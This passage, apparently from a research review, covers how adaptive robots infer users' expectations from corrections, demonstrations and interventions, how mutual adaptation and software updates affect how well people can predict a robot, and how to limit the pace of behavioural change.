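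The calculation also depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.07 would again give 0.78, although neither hypothesis would then explain the push well. She may have been steering the robot round a wet patch on the floor, for example. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), Bobu and colleagues deal with this by giving a correction less weight when the robot's hypotheses explain it poorly.

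Another remedy is to add a hypothesis for "some other reason", much like the one Sreedharan and colleagues proposed for people watching the office robot. In one example, this hypothesis starts at 0.1 and the other two at 0.45 each, and the push has a probability of 0.3 under the new hypothesis. After the push, the wide berth stays at about 0.45 and "some other reason" rises to 0.43. The robot would then do better to ask her than to change its route.

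Even an accurate model of a user's expectations may not give the robot a usable plan. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the behaviour a person expects may be impossible for the robot or far too inefficient, so they use the learned model to guide the planner without requiring it to follow the model exactly.

### Combining demonstrations with interventions

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a way to estimate expected motion without assuming a cost C. People demonstrate the motion they would choose or endorse for a known goal in a given situation. A statistical model fitted to these demonstrations gives each possible motion a probability. A second model, fitted to records of when people stepped in, estimates the chance that a motion would go ahead without any intervention. The method multiplies the two:

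$$\hat{p}(\xi \mid G, s) \propto \hat{p}_D(\xi \mid G, s) \times \hat{q}(\text{no intervention} \mid \xi, G, s)$$

Here ξ is the motion, G the goal and s the situation, and the subscript D marks the estimate from demonstrations alone. For the robot with the laundry, the numbers might look like this:

| Path past the armchair | Probability from demonstrations | Chance of no intervention | Product | Combined estimate |
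|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Slight curve | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Wide curve | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The direct path looks the most predictable based on the demonstrations alone, but the slight curve does after the reweighting. Interventions are worth including because demonstrations of whole movements can be expensive and physically impractical, and a person's movement may not suit the robot's body. People intervene while the robot is working, and the method can add the corrected motions to the demonstrations.

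Both kinds of evidence only partly reflect what a user expects. A demonstration shows how a person would do the job herself or would like the robot to do it, but some people interviewed about HERB expected the robot to move differently from a person. Asking people to demonstrate what they think the robot is about to do would measure their expectations more directly.

The chance of no intervention measures what people will tolerate. If the owner of the bumping robot steers it away from her chair every evening, the method will count the bump as less predictable, even though she sees it coming each time. Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge that both estimates are proxies and want researchers to check them in new conditions against how surprised people are and how accurately they anticipate the robot. Nobody has yet done this for the combined estimate.

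In the proposal's hospital robot example, the designers model a group rather than an individual. They collect demonstrations from patients and bystanders and test the result on other people. The same equations would work for one patient, but the designers would have far less data.

Many demonstrations are also poor, sometimes because of the robot's design. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. When a robot updated its behaviour only after the whole lesson, people couldn't see what their demonstrations had changed, so they couldn't aim the next ones at what it still got wrong. The resulting data was less varied, and the robot learned less from it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that a robot should state what it is unsure about, such as how to move around a laptop,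 before it asks for help. Its experiment compares this with a plain request and with a run-through of what the robot would currently do.

### When people step in, and when they don't

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene. Imagine a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Its user is more likely to take over if she expects it to hit the jar, if the jar is glass and not plastic, and if taking over is easy. In a simplified form of the model,

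$$P(\text{intervenes}) = \Phi(V_{\text{person}} - V_{\text{robot}} - c)$$

V_person is how well things would go if she took over, V_robot is how well she expects them to go if she doesn't, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ turns the balance of these into a probability, which is a half when the balance is zero.

A robot that treats silence as approval can be badly mistaken if it doesn't know c, the effort of intervening. Suppose the user dislikes the robot's path, and taking over would improve matters by 3 units. If the effort is 2, she will intervene 84 per cent of the time. If she is holding a baby and the effort is 4, she will intervene only 16 per cent of the time, although she dislikes the path just as much. In that case, there is about a 60 per cent chance that she will not intervene in any of three passes in a row.

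The robot might start with even odds that she is content, meaning she would gain nothing by taking over. After three silent passes, a robot that still assumes an effort of 2 will be 99.6 per cent sure she is content. If it knew about the baby, it would be only 63 per cent sure.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their method on a real robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Training ran for four rounds of three attempts each, and a person could take over with a game controller. After training, the arm succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28, who intervened at about 30 to 40 per cent of moments. The model predicted these interventions better than always assuming that nobody would intervene, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

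One part of the method comes closer to learning an individual's expectations than most work on personalisation does. It trains a network to represent what the person thinks the robot will do, because she has to decide whether to intervene before she sees the action. The software uses this network only to interpret her interventions, and discards it after training. A robot could instead keep the network and use it to choose movements she would expect. The network might not be accurate enough for that, though, because Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's mental models of the robot are correct. They showed every participant three runs beforehand to make them aware of the robot's abilities. An owner who misunderstands her robot most needs it to adapt, but her interventions would be the hardest to interpret.

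The timing of a correction is also evidence of what a person wants. Wang and colleagues trained a model on seven features of a robot arm's motion, including its legibility and how far it strayed from a smooth path to the goal, to predict when people would correct it. They then used the timing of corrections to infer where the person wanted the gripper to go. Timing improved the inference when the robot had data only on where the person had taken hold and which way she had begun to push, so a robot could respond before she had finished. Timing added little once the robot had data on where she let go. The smooth path came from a standard controller, so the model uses the same expected motion for everyone.

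Early corrections are easy to misread. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. A robot that treated every early correction as a sign of a serious mistake would therefore learn the wrong thing from people who considered it competent.

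### Learning household preferences from 40 answers

Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, studied whether a robot should do a task at all, a decision that comes before any movement. They interviewed five people aged 65 to 85, each of whom considered between 74 and 85 household tasks, with 173 different tasks in all. For each task, people chose whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it or leave it alone, and gave reasons and exceptions.

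The five people agreed very little, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One person trusted the robot to mix a birthday cake, and another was too particular about cooking to allow it. Every 100 scenarios would have needed about 77 explicit rules, so setting rules would have been almost as much work as deciding each case separately.

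Patel and Chernova's system, TAACo, relies on people having fewer reasons for their choices than there are tasks. The language model GPT-4 scores each part of a task against concepts such as "fragile" or "makes a lot of noise". A small neural network, trained only on one person's feedback, then learns how those concepts affect her choices. If she gives a reason that isn't among these concepts, the system adds it.

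| System, after 40 pieces of feedback | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules | 46% |
| TAACo without concepts | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 with the same feedback | about 61% |
| TAACo without training on people's reasons | 64% |
| TAACo | 71% |
| TAACo with concept scores corrected from people's own reasons | 89% |

The system did worse when it learned only from people's choices and not from their reasons. The gap between 71 and 89 per cent comes from concepts that GPT-4 and the person interpreted differently. In one case GPT-4 classified a pot as involving an open flame, and the robot would not put the pots away. With only ten pieces of feedback, TAACo did about as well as GPT-4. At one piece a day, an owner would take nearly six weeks to supply 40 pieces.

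The system tended to err on the side of caution. In 9 per cent of cases it would have done something the person had ruled out, and most of its other mistakes were tasks it skipped. This caution doesn't make the robot easy to predict, because an owner who expected it to follow her wishes exactly would be wrong about 29 per cent of tasks. If it simply did every task immediately, it would often annoy her, but she would soon learn what to expect. Patel and Chernova measured how well the robot could predict the person but did not test the reverse. TAACo can at least give a reason for its choice, and when the choice was right, its main reason matched one of the person's own 74 per cent of the time.

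### Estimating what a person understands during an encounter

A robot can also estimate what someone understands at that moment, without keeping a record of her. *I Need to Pass Through!* (Fujioka, Liu and Kanda, 2024) reports a six-day test in a shop with aisles only 75 centimetres wide, where a wheeled humanoid robot could get past customers only if they made room. The robot used a customer's reactions to its approach to estimate how well she understood that it needed to pass, and chose its movements accordingly.

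The robot got the chance to pass in 73.1 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent when it moved up and then waited for people to make space. With 50 customers in total, these percentages match 19 out of 26 and 4 out of 24, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. Fujioka and colleagues conclude that customers understood the robot more clearly. Some may have stepped aside just because it seemed more insistent, and asking them afterwards what they thought it was trying to do would help to distinguish these explanations. The adjusted-side controller in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* also responded within a single encounter, but it estimated where the walker would go, not what she had understood.

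What a person knows also depends on what she has been able to see. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes a system that tracks the objects in a scene and estimates what a person knows about them from what she could have observed. If a robot moves the sugar while its user is out of the room, she will expect it to reach for the old shelf. The robot can work this out without knowing anything else about her, and can tell her where the sugar is now before reaching for it.

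### Does adaptation help people predict the robot?

Recent studies of personalised behaviour mostly report ratings. *ProVox* (2025) compared an earlier system, Vocal Sandbox, with a new one that learned about people's preferences beforehand and offered help unprompted. People who worked with both rated them on seven qualities, including "predictable", and generally saw clear gains from the new system. Because it was both personalised and proactive, we can't tell from the overall ratings which change helped. People may also call a robot predictable simply because it is helpful, as may have happened in the ratings after HERB's tea task.

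*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested a software assistant with 34 people over ten interactions. Participants gave the adaptive version higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than a fixed one. The result may not carry over to robots, because a robot's mistakes can involve physical movement close to people rather than a bad suggestion on a screen.

Greater adaptability may, however, make a robot less predictable, as Pagliarani and colleagues warn. A user who has just learned how her robot behaves has to learn again when it changes. In *StretchBot* (2026), a very small pilot, three people exercised with a robot that either followed a script or adapted to them. They rated the adaptive version higher for adaptability (3.67 compared with 1.67) but lower for trust (2.67 compared with 3.33). The paper suggests that the script may have inspired more confidence because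 it was more predictable. This is plausible, but three people are too few to establish it.

None of these studies measured whether people could predict the robot better once it had adapted. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes work by Busch and colleagues that came closer. They had observers guess a robot's goal and used the guesses to improve its motion. The guesses show what people infer rather than what they like. According to *SLOT-V*, though, motion learned directly from observers doesn't easily transfer to new surroundings.

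Researchers could fill the gap by giving people the video test from the familiarisation experiments before and after the robot adapts to them. A second group would need to use a robot that doesn't adapt, because people also learn from watching.

Users can also be wrong about whether a robot has adapted at all. Dallas and colleagues found that people judge this from what they can see. In several of the studies they reviewed, scripted movements and glances convinced people that a robot was learning when it wasn't, and they put more effort into demonstrations that taught it nothing.

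A robot that updates overnight can mislead its user. After she corrects it, it repeats the unwanted movement all evening, so she concludes that it ignored her, and the next morning it surprises her by doing something else. The robot could prevent both the misunderstanding and the surprise by telling her when the change will take effect. A robot can also show what it has inferred through the way it moves. *Legible Shared Autonomy* reports that this cut users' effort by 47 per cent in a simulated test.

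### Several people in one home

A robot that combines everyone's corrections into a single estimate may learn nothing from them. Suppose one member of a household pushes the laundry robot away from the armchair and another pushes it back towards the shortest path, with the likelihoods reversed. The two corrections cancel and the robot's estimate returns to 0.5, even though the two people have clear and opposite expectations.

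A separate model for each person solves this only if the robot knows who is pushing it. It also divides the data. If four people give 40 pieces of feedback in total, each model gets about ten, and with that much feedback TAACo was no better than GPT-4.

The robot could start with a model of people similar to the user and adjust it to the individual. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) records which robots a person has used and how often, their knowledge of robotics, and whether they have used autonomous AI, on the grounds that experience shapes expectations. A model of people with similar experience may be a better starting point than a single average, but Chakraborti and colleagues doubt how useful models learned from crowds are for individuals when expectations of a task differ so widely.

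Having a separate model of each user doesn't help when two people are in the room together. If the robot changes its route depending on who is in the armchair, someone watching from the doorway may see it take two different paths for no visible reason. The robot should probably keep its routes through shared space the same for everyone, and adapt things that concern one person at a time, such as the height at which it hands over a cup.

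### Personal records

A robot that adapts to its users has to keep information they may not want anyone else to have. TAACo's model includes whether the user is asleep and whether guests are present, and people's reasons for refusing help can reveal an illness or a quarrel. Patel and Chernova limit the risk by training each model only on its own user's data, which can therefore stay in the home. However, their system uses GPT-4 to score the concepts, including any that came from the user's explanations, so some of the user's words leave the home unless the language model also runs there.

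Visitors and passers-by have usually not agreed to have their data collected. *A Service Robot in the Wild* describes collecting fuller data without people's knowledge as a serious breach of privacy, and asking every passer-by for consent as impractical. It also reports that people kept away from the robot when researchers stood nearby, so being open about the study would have changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to record. Fujioka and colleagues' approach suits public places better, because the robot can discard what it has learned about each customer as soon as they leave.

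Robots that share what they learn about people can also spread mistakes. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* notes that it is hard to keep several robots' understanding consistent without spreading incorrect assumptions. If one robot in a care home wrongly concludes that a resident likes it to come close, and shares that conclusion, she might have to correct all the robots in the building.

A home robot could keep only its conclusions, such as a probability of 0.92 that its user expects it to keep its distance, and delete the recordings behind them. This would better protect the user's privacy but make mistakes harder to undo. If the manufacturer later added the hypothesis that she pushes the robot away only when the dog is asleep by the chair, the robot would have to collect new corrections to test it, because the old ones would be gone.

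## Whether predictability improves with use

A robot that adapts to its user changes the behaviour she has just learned to predict. The user who pushed the laundry robot away from her armchair may already be used to its close route by the time it starts to take a wider one.

A simple model shows when this matters. It is an illustration, not a research finding. Suppose the robot passes 20 centimetres from the armchair and its user expects it to pass at 100, a gap of 80 centimetres. After each pass, she moves her expectation towards what the robot did by a fixed share of the gap, a. The robot moves its path towards what she expected by another fixed share, b. If the gap on one pass is gₙ, the gap on the next is

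$$g_{n+1} = (1-a-b)\,g_n$$

| Share closed by the user | Share closed by the robot | Gap after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −80% | 64% | −51% |

A minus sign means the two have swapped sides. In the bottom row, the user expects the robot at 28 centimetres on the second pass, but it goes by at 92. After three rounds, half the original gap remains, more than would remain if the robot had never changed and she had learned slowly.

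The gap between the robot's path and the path its user expects closes fastest when the shares of it that the robot and the user each close at a time add up to 1. The robot should therefore adapt faster the more slowly its user's expectations change. Real people don't learn this smoothly, and in the familiarisation experiments, longer lessons did not make their predictions more accurate. The robot also has to estimate what its user expects, so it may move its path in the wrong direction.

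### A stable robot and a changing one

*Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019) compared two versions of a ball-shaped toy robot, one that kept adapting and one that didn't. Sixteen people watched both versions roll around a table, for about ten minutes each. Both started with the same neural network, which turned sensor readings into movement. The network stayed fixed in the reactive version, while in the adaptive version it kept changing so that the robot's sensor readings would be varied yet predictable from earlier ones.

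Some people preferred the reactive robot because of its stable pattern. It mostly rolled in circles, but only two people mentioned this, so a pattern may reassure people even if they can't describe it. The researchers think the adaptive robot was too unpredictable because it changed so fast. They had set the speed of adaptation high enough for the robot to get out of a hollow in the table within 20 seconds. The adaptive network was supposed to help the robot's own software predict its sensor readings, but it seems to have made the robot harder for people to predict.

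The comments are only weak evidence, because none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. One side of the table had no wall, so people had to stop the robot from rolling off. The adaptive robot approached that edge more often, which gave people another reason to prefer the reactive one.

Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, put a wall around the table and repeated the comparison with 24 people. This time, people rated the adaptive robot about 0.8 points warmer on a seven-point scale, and also more likeable. They rated the two versions equally competent. But only the adaptive robot could now wobble and roll backwards, and this livelier movement may explain some of the warmth.

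Neither experiment tested whether people could predict what the robot would do next. The results suggest that people may enjoy changes in a robot's behaviour when they don't need to predict them, and like them less when they have to catch the robot.

Designers sometimes add variety to a robot's behaviour to keep people interested. In *Predictable Robots for Autistic Children*, Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021) made a robot less predictable by varying its behaviour more, and tested the effect on 24 autistic children in a robot-assisted programme. The children kept taking part in the activity, but they tended to look away from the less predictable robot more as time went on. The researchers think this could harm learning, especially in tasks that depend on looking.

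A study that counted only participation would have missed this effect. Schadenberg and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it may not apply to people who are not autistic, since predictability is particularly important to many autistic people. The severity of the children's autistic features and their ability to express themselves in words also affected how much they engaged with the activity.

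### When both sides adapt

In mutual adaptation, the robot and its user each change in response to the other. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, studied this with 51 people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm as it cleared two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to remove first. The researchers then programmed the arm to treat the other bottle as the better choice, as it would be if the preferred one were too heavy.

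For some people, the arm always went to the better bottle, whatever they did with the joystick, while for others it always followed their preference. The mutually adapting arm estimated how willing each person was to change their mind. The researchers modelled this willingness as α, the probability that a user who disagrees with the robot switches to its goal, and called it the user's adaptability.

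Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to α being 0.25 or 0.75. If the user insists on her own bottle once, the probability that α is 0.25 rises to 0.75, and if she insists again, it rises to 0.9. The robot then gives way. If she switches instead, the robot keeps going towards the better bottle.

By the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people with the mutually adapting arm had switched to its bottle. Three others had tried it and gone back to their own. With the arm that followed people's preferences, 15 of 17 kept their own bottle throughout. People trusted the mutually adapting arm significantly more than the one that ignored them, and about as much as the one that followed them. However, the researchers had warned people that the robot had "a mind of its own" only if it was going to adapt, and the lack of warning may explain some of the lower trust in the arm that ignored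 people.

The experiment measured people's choices and trust, not their predictions of the robot's behaviour. Mutual adaptation could make prediction harder, because the robot's next move depends on its estimate of the user, which she can't see. If two people in a home steer the arm the same way, it may resist one and follow the other because of what each did earlier.

The speed of adaptation can also change the behaviour that a person and a machine settle into. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had 20 people move a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden moves of a machine, which adjusted them to reduce a separate quantity. That quantity was always lowest when the machine's move matched the person's.

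The researchers tested seven speeds of adaptation for the machine. At the slowest, the person and the machine settled where neither could do better by changing alone. At the fastest, they settled at a point that was better for the person, who could in effect choose a move knowing how the machine would respond.

This seems to conflict with the toy robot experiment, where fast adaptation put some people off. One likely reason for the difference is that the machine in the game always followed the same rule, so people could learn how it would respond even though its moves kept changing, whereas the toy robot's rule itself changed. A robot that always steps aside when someone approaches, for example, adapts from moment to moment but is still consistent.

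In another experiment, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine try slightly different rules and keep moving towards those that gave it better results. It gradually steered people to the outcome that was best for the machine but worse for them, although they were still making the best choices open to them. A closer match between a robot and its user therefore doesn't prove that the robot has adapted to her, because she may have done most of the adapting.

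### What happens over weeks and months

In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) followed six blind people who used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, they could press a button to make the robot ask people to move or help, or deal with it themselves.

At first, people tried out the robot's functions to see what they did, but later they used them for particular purposes. They increasingly let the robot do the asking in noisy or crowded places, but still spoke for themselves in quiet ones. They also pressed the button for a description of their surroundings less out of curiosity and more to find out something specific.

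These users had learned where the robot was useful, so they came to rely on it more selectively rather than simply more. The study was small, though, and was about people's strategies and preferences, so their predictions may not have improved as much as their use of the robot did.

Other studies measured how much people used a robot. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), families generally used their robot less as the novelty wore off, but use of its main activities fell less than use of its jokes and dances. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a robot that led mental exercises for people with dementia in nine homes. Participants completed 31 sessions in a week, and six of the nine homes met the usual target of at least two sessions. When people fell short, it was often because of technical faults rather than a lack of motivation.

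The amount of use is therefore a poor guide to predictability. An owner may use her robot less because she is bored with it, because it keeps breaking down, or because she has learned which jobs it does badly. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that research teams record faults, such as lost network connections and failures to dock with the charger, and how long the robot takes to recover. Researchers could use this record to at least distinguish a drop in use caused by breakdowns from one caused by boredom.

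According to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), most studies of robots in public places look at single encounters or combine results from different people, and few follow the same person over repeated visits. Combined results can be misleading because, if the visitors who found a robot confusing don't come back, the remaining visitors will seem to understand it better even if nobody has learned anything. Workplaces avoid this problem to some extent, because the same people return every day. But when Fraune and Knepper spoke to warehouse workers who had spent months around robots, they collected the workers' opinions and did not ask them to predict what the robots would do.

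Long use can also give people false beliefs about a robot. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) describes a long-term experiment in which people confided more and more in a robot with little ability to adapt, and felt that it was getting to "know them". Someone who believes this may expect the robot to remember things it never stored.

### Learning, boredom and complacency

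Users can become more confident in a robot without getting better at predicting what it will do. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's hardware may wear out while its user grows more confident because nothing has gone wrong. In their view, the most important case is a user who trusts a robot too much after many routine handovers, which a single-session study can't detect.

Suppose a robot drops one cup in 50. At one cup a day, about 55 per cent of its users would see no drops in the first 30 days. Even if it dropped one cup in 20, about a fifth of them would see none. After such a month, a user has good reason to think the robot doesn't drop every third cup, but she can't tell whether it drops one in 20 or one in 200. If she stops holding her hand under the cup, she is relying on the lower rate, which she hasn't been able to confirm.

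*Responsible Personalisation* warns that long-term users can become over-reliant on a robot before anyone notices. It cites an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robot pet. This differs from overtrust in handovers, because someone can depend on a robot emotionally and still predict its behaviour accurately.

Researchers could separate these changes by testing the same people every few weeks and recording several measures each time. The table gives expected patterns, not results.

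| What is changing | Correct predictions in new situations | Amount of use | Checking and stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user predicts better | Rise | Could rise or fall | Falls where the robot is reliable, continues where it isn't |
| The novelty fades | Stay about the same | Falls | Could rise or fall |
| The user becomes complacent | Stay the same or fall | Could rise or fall | Falls everywhere |

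A test of whether users get better at predicting a robot needs to include new situations, because a user may only have memorised the robot's route past her armchair. It also needs some situations in which the robot fails, since a complacent user would do well if the robot always succeeded.

### Updates that make old knowledge wrong

A software update can suddenly change a robot's behaviour long after its user has formed a mental model of it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of such changes in an online game. Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with help from an AI assistant called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. They could accept its advice or take longer to work out the correct answer themselves. To do well, they had to learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong.

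Halfway through 150 rounds, some players received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Those whose update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no new kinds of mistake, did better than players with no update. For the others, Marvin started to make mistakes about objects that it used to get right. These players did worse than players with no update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. Their results levelled off as they got used to the new version.

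Under the game's payment rules, a better assistant can lead to worse results. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for working out the answer themselves. Suppose a player knows that Marvin is always wrong about blue squares, which make up a fifth of the objects, and always right about everything else. If she accepts its advice on everything but blue squares, she earns 3.2 cents per object on average.

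In the worst case, the update fixes the blue squares but makes Marvin wrong about 15 per cent of all objects, none of them blue squares. If the user doesn't change her habits, she now earns only 0.2 cents per object. She would earn 1 cent per object if she ignored everything she has learned and accepted all of Marvin's advice.

Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained software to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate overall, but it got right only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases that the first had got right, depending on the task and the type of software. Penalising new mistakes during training made updates more compatible, with little loss of accuracy at first but more as compatibility increased. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020)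 extends this method to account for each user's history with the system, though the benefit varied widely between users.

The game tested advice on a screen, where a player who accepted wrong advice lost 16 cents and found out immediately. A change in a robot's movement could be more dangerous, because a person may not discover that the robot has a new way of handing over a cup until the cup is already falling.

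Even an improvement in a robot's behaviour can cause problems. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot's learned behaviour may get better while its user still believes what she learned in her first session. For example, a robot might always pause before letting go of a cup, until an update lets it sense her grip and release the cup at once. The handover is faster, but she may still be counting on the pause to get a better hold.

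### Limiting the pace of change

The gap-closing model gives a reason to keep changes small. If a robot moves its path 10 centimetres in the same direction on every pass, and its user closes 0.3 of the gap each time, her expectation will end up about 33 centimetres behind the robot's path. This lag is the step size divided by the share of the gap she closes, so steps of 3 centimetres would reduce it to 10 centimetres. Scheunemann and colleagues also expected slower adaptation to help, but neither of their experiments compared different adaptation speeds.

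Small steps can still add up. A path that shifts by 1 centimetre a week will have moved half a metre in a year, although nobody would notice any one step. Someone who visits twice a year would be surprised, and so might the owner if she had stopped paying attention. A robot therefore needs a limit on how far its behaviour can move in total from what its users were first taught, as well as a limit on each step. The kind of change also matters. In the game with Marvin, the compatible and incompatible updates raised accuracy by the same amount but had opposite effects on players' results.

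A robot can also announce a change in its behaviour. *I See What You Did There*, another study by Schadenberg and colleagues, found that people's opinion of a robot's competence depended on whether they could see what it was responding to, partly because this affected how unpredictable it seemed. The paper suggests that a robot should add an explanatory action when someone may have missed the cause of its response. The same argument supports announcing changes in an adaptive robot, because people can rarely see the cause, which may be a push the robot received last week or an overnight update. The study didn't test such announcements.

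An announcement should tell people what will be different, such as "I now stay a metre away from the armchair." Hearing that a robot has a mind of its own may prepare someone for a surprise, but it doesn't help her predict what the surprise will be. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) applies the model of adaptability to a robot that can talk to its partner, in a task where both must turn a table the same way. Speech is useful there because the person can act on it immediately. A list of 12 changes after an update is much harder to use, and visitors won't have heard it.

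A third remedy is a reset button, which would return the robot to behaviour the user already knows. Players in the game who had an incompatible update did worse than those who had none, which gives this idea some indirect support. But a reset is most useful soon after a change. Once the user has learned the new behaviour, going back is another incompatible update. A reset would also surprise the other people in a shared home. The button should undo changes to habits such as routes and timing but keep safety repairs, because otherwise a user who only wanted the old route back could also bring back a dangerous fault.

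Some behaviour should probably not adapt to individuals. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a robot should move more predictably the less certain it is, and fall back on simple, recognisable behaviour in untested conditions. A person who sees the robot stop and draw in its arm should know what that means, whatever the robot has learned since she last saw it. They haven't tested this proposal, but they cite evidence that people are slow to regain trust after something goes wrong, and warn that one unexplained lunge may affect trust more than many ordinary movements do.

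Pollmann and Ziegler (2021) argue in *A Pattern Approach to Comprehensible and Pleasant Human–Robot Interaction* that people can learn what to expect from a robot only if it behaves consistently. They propose 40 patterns of movement, light and other non-verbal behaviour that designers could use in many different robots. These patterns are for robots that offer company and entertainment, but manufacturers could agree on similar conventions for how a robot gives way, stops or lets go of an object.

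Strangers benefit most from fixed conventions. An owner can learn her robot's habits over months, but a stranger may meet it only once, and its adaptations to the owner may make it less predictable to anyone else. However much it adapts, a robot should keep the same distance from strangers and give the same signal before every turn. It should also keep pausing before it lets go of a cup, even if its owner eventually finds the pause tedious, because a guest who has used another robot with the same pause will know to wait.
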